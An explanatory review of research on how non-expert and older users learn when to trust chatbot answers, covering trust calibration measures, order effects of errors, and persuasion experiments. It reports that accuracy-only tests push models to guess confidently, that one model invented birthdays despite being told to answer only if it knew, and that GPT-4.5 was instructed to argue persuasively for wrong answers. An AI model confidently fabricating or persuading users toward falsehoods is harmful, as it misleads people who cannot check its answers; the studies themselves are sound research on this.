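# How non-expert and older users learn when to trust chatbot answers

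## Trust, reliance and calibration, and how they are measured

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about medicines, pensions, tenancy rules and what to cook. Many are non-expert users, meaning that they lack specialist knowledge of the question they ask or of how the chatbot works. How much the answers help them depends partly on how often the chatbot is right and partly on whether they notice when it is wrong. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. The newer experiments have mostly recruited students and paid online workers. Few have recruited older adults, whom researchers define as people aged about 60 or 65 and over.

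Someone with a sore back might ask a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and get a few tidy paragraphs within seconds. The answer may be entirely right, but the person has little to judge it by, because someone who knew enough to check the answer would have had little need to ask.

### How a fluent answer comes to be wrong

The system behind a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage with words likely to come next. This training readily makes the model's writing fluent, but it doesn't ensure that what the model writes is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the difference to how regular a fact is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it well. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if the date appeared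 once or never in the training text, though it can still produce a date in the right form. The researchers derive a minimum error rate for models after this first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the errors that remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so developers who tune a model for high scores also tune it to guess. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Evaluating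 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) still reports it in the most advanced ones.

To the user, the invented date looks just like a correct one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLMs present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes the errors hard to detect.

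### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. With a chatbot, trust is the expectation that the answers will serve the user well. Reliance is what the user then does, such as taking or not taking ibuprofen after asking the chatbot about it.

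Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Each step can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because they lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Someone else may have little faith in a chatbot but follow its advice because the pharmacy is shut and they can't ask a pharmacist.

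In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits. For a single chatbot answer, overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

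Verification protects against both. It means checking an answer against something other than the answer itself, such as the leaflet in a medicine packet or a pharmacist. Rereading the answer for signs of doubt does not count. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, also count a user's own knowledge of the field as a means of verification. Non-experts lack that knowledge, so they can only use outside sources.

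Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes calibration as the accuracy of the trust judgment. The term also applies to reliance. A user who accepts nine in ten answers from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten is calibrated on average.

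Lee and See recognized that an overall match between trust and capability is an incomplete measure, so they added resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable from less capable automation. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but doubts it on tax thresholds has specific trust. Discrimination applies the idea to individual answers, and means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones.

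### A hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. Ruth has heard that it is right 90% of the time, so she accepts 90 answers, chosen at random. On average, 81 of those will be right and 9 wrong. Daniel accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Irene accepts all 100.

| | Ruth | Daniel | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 81 | 81 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 9 | 3 | 10 |
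| Acceptance rate | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Ruth accepts nine of the chatbot's ten errors and Daniel accepts only three, but their average acceptance rates make Ruth look like the better user. Her rate equals the chatbot's accuracy, while Daniel's, at 84%, looks a little too low. Ruth has no discrimination at all, because she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model with the same problem. It attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors.

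Irene, who accepts every answer, makes the most good decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected), with 90 to Daniel's 88 and Ruth's 82. Accepting everything is hard to beat on this count when the chatbot is this accurate. Daniel avoids seven of Irene's errors but needlessly rejects nine right answers, so he does better than her only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may not be true for a recipe, but it almost certainly is for the ibuprofen question, where a needless rejection means a phone call to a pharmacist.

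Daniel, who is invented, is also better at telling right answers from wrong ones than participants in a real study were. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed adults in the United States (median age 34, range 18 to 79) questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Counting ties as half, Ruth would score 0.5 and Daniel 0.8. A user who accepted as many right answers as Daniel, but whose decisions discriminated only as well as those participants' estimates, would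 accept about seven in ten wrong answers.

The models in that experiment, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are long out of date. The researchers also picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right, and these figures don't show how accurate current chatbots are. The participants' use of the answers is more informative. In the multiple-choice rounds, they could overrule the model, but they went along with it in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so overruling it made their answers less accurate on balance.

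The models' internal confidence, which the participants never saw, separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but still far from perfectly. Yona and colleagues find values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model that errs 25% of the time must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A cautious user who went by the same signal would face the same tradeoff, with less overreliance but a great deal of underreliance.

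### What researchers record, and what they miss

Researchers can measure any link in Lee and See's chain. The easiest method is a trust rating, in which participants mark how far they agree with a statement about the system. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) offers a longer questionnaire that assesses how reliable an LLM seems to its users. Ratings are the right tool for measuring trust as an attitude, but they cannot show whether the trust is deserved, because they do not measure the chatbot's actual accuracy.

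Single trust ratings also hide distinctions that people make in their own words. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent reported trusting an answer completely where a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% where it had to be correct, which one position on a slider cannot record. Of those who used LLMs, 49% said that their experience of false answers had not changed their trust, but that trust may have been high or low to begin with, and one respondent had been very sceptical from the beginning.

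Asking people whether their trust is well placed does not establish whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, drawn from students and early-career professionals. Those who trusted their chosen system more also felt surer that their trust matched its performance (standardised coefficient 0.63). The study did not measure how well the systems performed, and Rehman warns that felt calibration may differ from actual calibration. Attitude scores can even predict behaviour in the wrong direction. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

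A stated intention to check an answer is one step closer to behaviour. Opinion surveys usually ask about something similar, a self-reported habit. In a survey by the consultancy EY, cited by Ryser and colleagues, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify what an AI system produces. These answers record what people believe they do, or feel they ought to do. People who intend to check may not do so, because checking takes time and effort, or because the answer is so plausible that checking seems pointless.

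Behavioural measures record what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares the measures used in 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay participants or crowd workers. One measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of decisions in which the participant agrees with the AI's advice. It does not distinguish people who followed the advice from people who would have given the same answer without it. To separate them, most experimenters now have participants answer before and after seeing the advice. The switch fraction is the share of decisions that participants change after seeing it.

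When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that a boiler repair will cost £200, sees an estimate of £300 and settles on £275 has moved three-quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

None of these figures reflects whether the advice was good or bad. A person who abandons a right answer for a wrong one raises the switch fraction as much as a person who does the reverse. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, does measure correctness, but it doesn't show how people reached their decisions. Irene, for example, made 90 good decisions without using any judgement.

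Ten of the reviewed experiments therefore use a finer measure, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It includes only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice.

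This is the most precise of the common measures, but it suits everyday users poorly because it requires them to answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's reply. Someone asking about ibuprofen may have no answer to give. If they are made to guess, guess wrong, and then accept a wrong reply, the case is not counted, because both the person and the AI were wrong. The older method counts it as overreliance, because it only checks whether the user accepted a wrong answer. The older method is safer for non-experts, since the harm at issue is a wrong answer reaching someone who lacks the knowledge to question it.

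Reliance is also harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and that users may accept its general direction but doubt a particular claim. They note that influence builds over several exchanges, without a clear point at which the user accepts what the chatbot says. They recommend tracking more kinds of behaviour, including follow-up questions and clicks on sources, and planting known errors in controlled studies.

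A click is a logged action, but the log does not show whether the person read the page, understood it or compared it with the answer. It also misses people who check by phoning a pharmacist instead.

### Dependence without a change in trust

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, recorded both a trust rating and a behaviour from people using a simple, non-conversational decision aid. They recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed data from 80 of them, excluding those whose unaided answers were so poor that they had probably not engaged with the task.

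Participants saw images made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and had to pick the more common colour. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. After a practice round, they completed six blocks of 50 images. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points per block, rising from 50% to 100% for half the participants and falling from 100% to 50% for the rest. After every ten images, participants rated on a sliding scale how much they agreed that they could trust the system. Dependence, the behavioural measure, was the proportion of times participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their first answer.

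Dependence on the aid followed its reliability, rising by about two percentage points a block in the group whose aid improved and falling by about three in the group whose aid got worse. Neither slope was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was (*p* < .001). Accuracy after the advice diverged much more strongly, as expected given the changes in the aid's reliability. Trust ratings on a sliding scale showed no difference between the groups, no change over the blocks and no divergence, so the ratings alone would not have revealed that reliability affected dependence. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on trust, and an earlier experiment of similar design, by Rittenberg and colleagues, found that trust fell in both groups. Neither experiment found that rated trust rose as the aid improved.

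Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. This does not explain how they switched to the aid's answer more often when it was more reliable. They may have relied on how sure they felt about each image, though the experiment did not test this. When the aid was always right, it disagreed with participants only on images they had misjudged, and had perhaps been unsure about. When it was right half the time, many disagreements were about images they had judged correctly. People who switched only when they felt unsure would therefore switch more often with the better aid, without judging how reliable it was. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets usually has no first impression of the facts to compare with the reply.

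## First impressions and early errors

Holland and colleagues gave two groups aids with the same range of reliability, but one group saw most of the errors at the start and the other saw most of them at the end. Designs like this test for an order effect, a difference in trust caused by when errors appear rather than how many there are. Suppose Joan and Peter each ask a chatbot 20 questions and each get one wrong answer, Joan on her second question and Peter on his nineteenth. If they judged the chatbot only by how many answers it got right, they would trust it equally. If Joan trusts it less than Peter does, early experience has counted for more, which psychologists call primacy, and if Peter trusts it less, recent experience has counted for more, which they call recency. If Joan had seen three errors and Peter only one, her lower trust might just be a fair response to a worse record.

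### Trust before the first answer

Joan and Peter had expectations of the chatbot before they typed anything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust that people learn from trust that stems from their disposition or situation. A company's reputation, its advertising and years of finding usable answers through search engines can shape what a newcomer expects. Experimenters separate these influences from order effects by randomly assigning people to see errors early or late, so that both groups start with roughly the same expectations.

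People seem fairly receptive to LLMs at first. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that argued for a true claim persuaded participants in 81% of first trials, before they knew its record. In the searches that *The Decision to Verify* (2026) analyses, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if trust made people accept more answers without helping them tell which ones to accept.

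A short description can change how people treat a system they have not yet used. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, tested this on 42 students aged 18 to 39, all from computer science courses at an American university. Each student did a practice job interview by video and, some days later, rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety. Half then read that a graduate student had built the feedback system with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it was a deep neural network that Meta had built and trained on 63 million news articles. There was no AI, and trained researchers scored everyone's interviews by the same method.

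Students who had read the grander description gave ratings closer to the system's (*p* = .007) and shifted their earlier ratings further towards the system's (*p* = .004). They also said they were more willing to apply its advice (*p* = .044). Their stated trust was not significantly higher (*p* = .269), though with 21 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Chu and colleagues made six such comparisons, and only the two results about ratings, which are also the closest to behaviour, would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

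The students who relied more on the system got no better feedback than the others, though it is reasonable to expect more of a large company's model than of a student project. The experiment did not measure whether the system's scores were correct, so it can't show whether these students relied on it too much. Chu and colleagues suspect that the description had this effect because the students understood the technical terms. Someone who has never heard of a neural network might learn only the company's name from it.

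*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which telling people how accurate a system was could also increase their reliance on it. An accuracy figure is at least relevant to whether someone should accept an answer, whereas Chu's students read nothing about accuracy.

### Insects and cooking videos

Whether early errors matter may depend on the user's expertise. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that an image classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) had supposedly chosen. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Highlighting marked the parts of each photograph that supposedly explained the choice, but an entomologist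 had added it by hand. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 56 were novices, mostly computing students, and 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order of the right and wrong names made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, although it was wrong more often than right. Among the people with training, those who saw the wrong names first reported much lower average trust across the eight ratings.

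That average exaggerates the bias because participants were rating what they had seen so far, and the two groups had seen different shares of correct names until the last photograph. The table gives those shares at each rating.

| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right names first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 48% |
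| Wrong names first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 48% |

Averaged over the eight ratings, the classifier's record was about 80% correct for one group and 17% for the other, so even a perfectly fair observer would have reported different levels of trust. The closing questions are a better test of whether order matters, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Order had a real effect on estimates of the classifier's accuracy, which were still lower among trained participants who had started with the wrong names (*p* < .001). Its effect on the closing trust questionnaire just missed significance (*p* = .055).

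The written comments show the same pattern. Of the 28 trained participants who saw the right names first, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight wrote that their trust had risen, and 11 said that they did not trust the classifier at all. One of them noticed that the classifier had improved but had already given up on it, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

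Nourani and colleagues conclude that the novices over-relied on the classifier because they couldn't detect its errors. That is a plausible reason for their steady trust, but the experiment did not test it. A test could have told some novices which names were wrong. The novices also made no decision that depended on the names, so the experiment shows that they trusted the classifier too much, but not whether they would have acted on that trust. The researchers suggest showing newcomers examples of right and wrong outputs before they start, and explaining the errors to novices, but they did not test these suggestions.

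For *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues analysed results from 110 university students, who had to work out whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students had 30 cooking videos, which they could watch themselves or search for actions and objects with a tool. Four rules involved things that the tool recognised reliably, and four involved things that it missed or confused. Some students encountered the tool's strengths first, while others encountered its weaknesses first.

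Students who began with the tool's strengths misjudged more of the rules than those who began with its weaknesses, though order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The evidence for this is indirect, because order had no significant effect on how long students took or how many searches they ran, so the logs don't clearly show that either group checked more. The students who began with the weaknesses also underestimated how well the tool did at the things it was good at.

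Half the students also saw explanations of the tool's results, but these did not remove the effect. When students were asked afterwards to predict what the tool would recognise, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

### One error, early or late

Both of these systems made many errors. A chatbot user is more likely to meet an occasional bad mistake among good answers, and several experiments test something closer to that. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) compared the effects of a substantial error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm with those of one after long use. The early error reduced people's reliance on the algorithm sharply and persistently, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary drop. The timing had no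 significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, also found that early errors did more damage than late ones. Their 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, while reliance fell only after early ones. Both soon recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an isolated mistake. If so, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an automated adviser after seeing it err, should be strongest at the beginning.

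In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that trust was lowest after late errors. Their 364 online participants, aged 18 to 71, played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw a classifier's verdicts on 14 images. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, either mild or severe, by flagging something harmless as dangerous on the first image, the last or one in between. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

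In Freel and colleagues' study, trust averaged 2.72 after a severe mistake on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one there. Across both levels of severity, it averaged 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first, so timing by itself made little difference. In comparisons of individual groups, the drop after a severe late mistake was significant only in the military role. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could have missed a subtle effect in the moderator role.

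*When the AI is wrong*, a student conference abstract by Mesters, describes a similar pattern in trust. The 197 people in the analysis estimated how much of an image was orange, with advice from a simulated assistant that was wrong in 10% of trials. They rated the assistant as more trustworthy if its error came early than if it came late, but there was no significant difference in how far they followed its advice.

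Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) found only a slight order effect in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, a study with almost twice as many participants as Freel's. They recruited 713 people online, with an average age of about 35, for two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI model had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or drag it to where they thought the face was. In the first experiment, 359 people saw 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

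The groups differed most clearly in how far they went along with wrong boxes on the harder photographs. Pesenti and colleagues measured this by how much of the model's box the participant's final box covered. The average was 0.19 for people who had met most of the errors early and 0.24 for each of the other two groups. The gap is small, but somewhat larger relative to the lowest score one could expect. Half the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would still have scored about 0.125. All three groups scored close to that on the easier photographs. They rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7.

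In the second experiment, 354 people first worked with a model that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. The researchers then told them that the model had been updated, and everyone completed the same second session, at 60% accuracy. By the end, the groups did not differ in agreement with the model or in trust. This tests whether a bad first session carries over, though it is not quite a test of order because the groups had met different numbers of errors. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

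### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement probably comes from when the researchers measured trust. Freel and colleagues asked for one trust rating, straight after the last image, so people in the late-error groups had just seen the mistake. If a late error lowers trust only temporarily, as Kim and colleagues found, the drop would have been largest at that point, and a few more correct verdicts might have reversed it. Several participants who saw the classifier fail on the first image wrote that the next 13 images had changed their minds.

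The severity of an error also matters. Kim and colleagues studied substantial errors, and the low trust in Freel's experiment followed severe ones. A mild error on the last image did not visibly reduce trust.

Users must also notice an error before it can change their trust. This would explain how Nourani's novices behaved, and Mesters suspects that many participants missed the faulty advice. But noticing an error may not be enough to change later behaviour. In Pesenti's experiment, early errors made people less willing to accept wrong boxes, but only on hard photographs. On easy ones, they could see where the face was and didn't need to rely on their impression of the model. Order effects may therefore be strongest when people can recognise the early errors but are unsure about the later answers. No one has tested this directly, but it fits the results of both the face and insect experiments.

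The effect of control over the output is harder to assess. Pesenti's participants could put the box wherever they liked, which fits Kim's finding that timing matters less when people have control. But Kahr's participants also had control, since they gave their own assessment after seeing the advice, and early errors still reduced their reliance. Control also doesn't necessarily make people better judges of advice. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), participants forecast stock prices with an algorithm's help. When they could set the final forecast freely, their reliance on a good algorithm and on a poor one did not differ significantly. People with that freedom might ignore the timing of errors because they pay little attention to performance at all.

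In these experiments too, attitudes and behaviour did not change together. Late errors in Kahr's experiment lowered trust but not reliance. In Pesenti's, the order of errors slightly affected behaviour but not ratings. A claim that early errors "damage trust" could therefore be true of only one of these measures.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from studies of classifiers and forecasting aids whose outputs were plainly right or wrong. No experiment yet appears to have compared people shown a chatbot's error early with people shown the same error late.

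In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people an LLM's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Trust dropped immediately and recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of the answers' reliability. Participants evidently thought the later answers were good but were still reluctant to trust the model. Each participant also saw one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exercise control. Trust recovered at the same pace with all three. The results show that an early LLM error can still affect trust over the next 17 questions. The study didn't include late errors, so it can't establish whether they would do less damage.

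In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people followed chatbots' instructions for applying cybersecurity policies on a Windows computer. Among those who used a deliberately bad chatbot, trust rose and fell with each output and had no apparent link to the order of the tasks. People trusted both good and bad chatbots less when they could not follow the directions on their own screen. One participant opened the wrong application and stopped trusting the chatbot completely when its directions did not work there. Those directions were correct. The chatbot's advice about the firewall was wrong, but that was not why the participant lost trust in it.

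Noticing errors probably matters with chatbots too, since whether users notice an error depends on what they know. A non-expert is likely to notice when a menu isn't where the chatbot said it would be, or when the chatbot gets their home town wrong, but may well miss incorrect information about a drug interaction, even if it comes early. First impressions of a chatbot could therefore depend on the errors that are easiest to notice, which may not be the most important ones.

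The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to chatbot use. The insect experiment took about 20 minutes and Freel's about 14, while people may use a chatbot for months, on subjects they choose themselves. Participants in an experiment also continue to the last image, so they see later correct answers that might restore their trust. A person at home who gets a bad answer in the first week can stop using the chatbot before seeing any later correct answers.

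## Learning a chatbot's accuracy through repeated use

People who keep using a chatbot may see hundreds of answers within a few months, but they often don't find out whether an answer was right. Repeated use may therefore not correct a misleading first impression of how accurate the chatbot is.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of how people come to rely on an automated assistant. In the model, a person remembers each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. In a similar situation, they draw on those outcomes, giving most weight to recent and frequent ones, and use the assistant if they expect it to do better than the alternative. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability came close to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience. Those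 people were looking for a red circle in aerial images, so they could find out whether the assistant had pointed the right way. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets often has no clear outcome to remember. If the chatbot says yes and they feel fine afterwards, the answer seems right, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, which seldom causes symptoms.

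### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn about an LLM's accuracy with and without feedback. In the first, 123 American psychology students with an average age of about 22 answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

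Each student then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor". This was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The conversations averaged a little over a minute, and afterwards the student could change their answer.

The adviser established a record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never with the rest. These conversations covered two questions the student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the student's first answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. Jones and colleagues measured reliance by whether the student ended up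 choosing the adviser's answer.

In this experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they came to rely more on an adviser that had been right more often. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had always been wrong. Even 61% was well above the roughly 40% the researchers expected to switch by chance. Students who had seen four wrong answers rated their willingness to follow the adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, even though most of them had just followed it.

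The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The adviser now persuaded 90% of students after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after four wrong answers. The students reported that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors, but they relied on it no more than on the others.

Because these two experiments took place at different times, their students might have differed in other ways. The third experiment removed that problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also gave the adviser a much harder final task, which was always to argue for the wrong answer to the question that the student had most confidently answered correctly. Students' average confidence in those answers was 95%. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving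 reasons. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer for the wrong one.

| Adviser's earlier record | Saw the correct answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they relied far more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, they followed the adviser with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

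### How a good record makes a wrong answer persuasive

Feedback protected students who had a bad adviser, but students who had a good one were more likely to abandon a right answer if they had seen feedback (67%, the highest figure in the table) than if they had not (38%). Jones and colleagues do not report a separate test of that difference, but the effect of feedback depended on the adviser's record (*p* < .001).

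Those 67% made a reasonable choice in following the adviser, even though it turned out to be wrong. They had seen it get four answers out of four right, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Someone who started with no opinion about either side's accuracy and judged only by these results would put the odds at five to one that the adviser was right in the next disagreement.

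The first experiment produced the same result on questions that students were unsure about. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded 96% of students when it finally argued for a wrong answer, compared with 71% for an adviser with a mixed record.

People can learn from an adviser's record how often it is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. Feedback on past answers can give a user the calibration Ruth had in the earlier example of the hundred answers, but not, by itself, Daniel's discrimination. The better a chatbot's record, the more reason people have to accept its next answer, even when that answer is wrong.

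### Resisting a wrong answer without learning from it

Students who got no feedback could evidently tell that some of the adviser's arguments were poor. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. But on the final question, students who had heard four wrong answers relied on the adviser as much as those who had heard four right ones.

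Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They may have needed someone to confirm that they were right before drawing that conclusion. A user who dismisses one odd answer about a recipe might likewise trust the chatbot as much as before.

This resistance also depended on people's confidence in their first answer. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim from the LLM than a false one. The gap was about one point among people who were 50% confident, and non-experts are usually closer to that group.

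### Reliance that starts high

The fourth experiment recruited U.S. adults with an average age of 37 and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Some participants received advice from another participant, whom the researchers had also told which answer to argue for. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers afterwards.

In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase, but after a mix of right and wrong answers it persuaded only 55%. Reliance had started so high that it had little room to rise. A good record may still have helped a little, because GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in most of the first conversations, which inflated the 83% figure. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, though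 the result was weaker with a different starting figure.

Human advisers started lower, at 50%, and gained almost nothing from being right. They persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. What the advisers wrote is a more likely reason than prejudice against human advice, because nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, and those with a human guessed correctly only about half the time. Even when arguing for the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A person who reads that argument and then learns that the answer was correct may well think the adviser was lucky.

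An adviser can benefit from a good record without making any argument. One-line hints persuaded far fewer students than conversations did (17% against 42% overall), but students who got feedback still followed good hints more than bad ones. The record's effect on whether students switched did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. People may therefore learn how far to rely on a chatbot from its record, as they would with a bathroom scale, while its fluent arguments separately make it more persuasive.

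### How far these experiments apply to ordinary use

The finding that people do not learn without feedback comes from the second and third experiments, whose participants were students aged about 21. The fourth experiment had older participants, but all of them received feedback. GPT-4.5, which the students used, has since been withdrawn, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the adviser also had instructions to persuade people and permission to invent facts. A chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may retract it when the user objects. The students had no money at stake, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking things up, whereas people at home can check an answer and so give themselves feedback.

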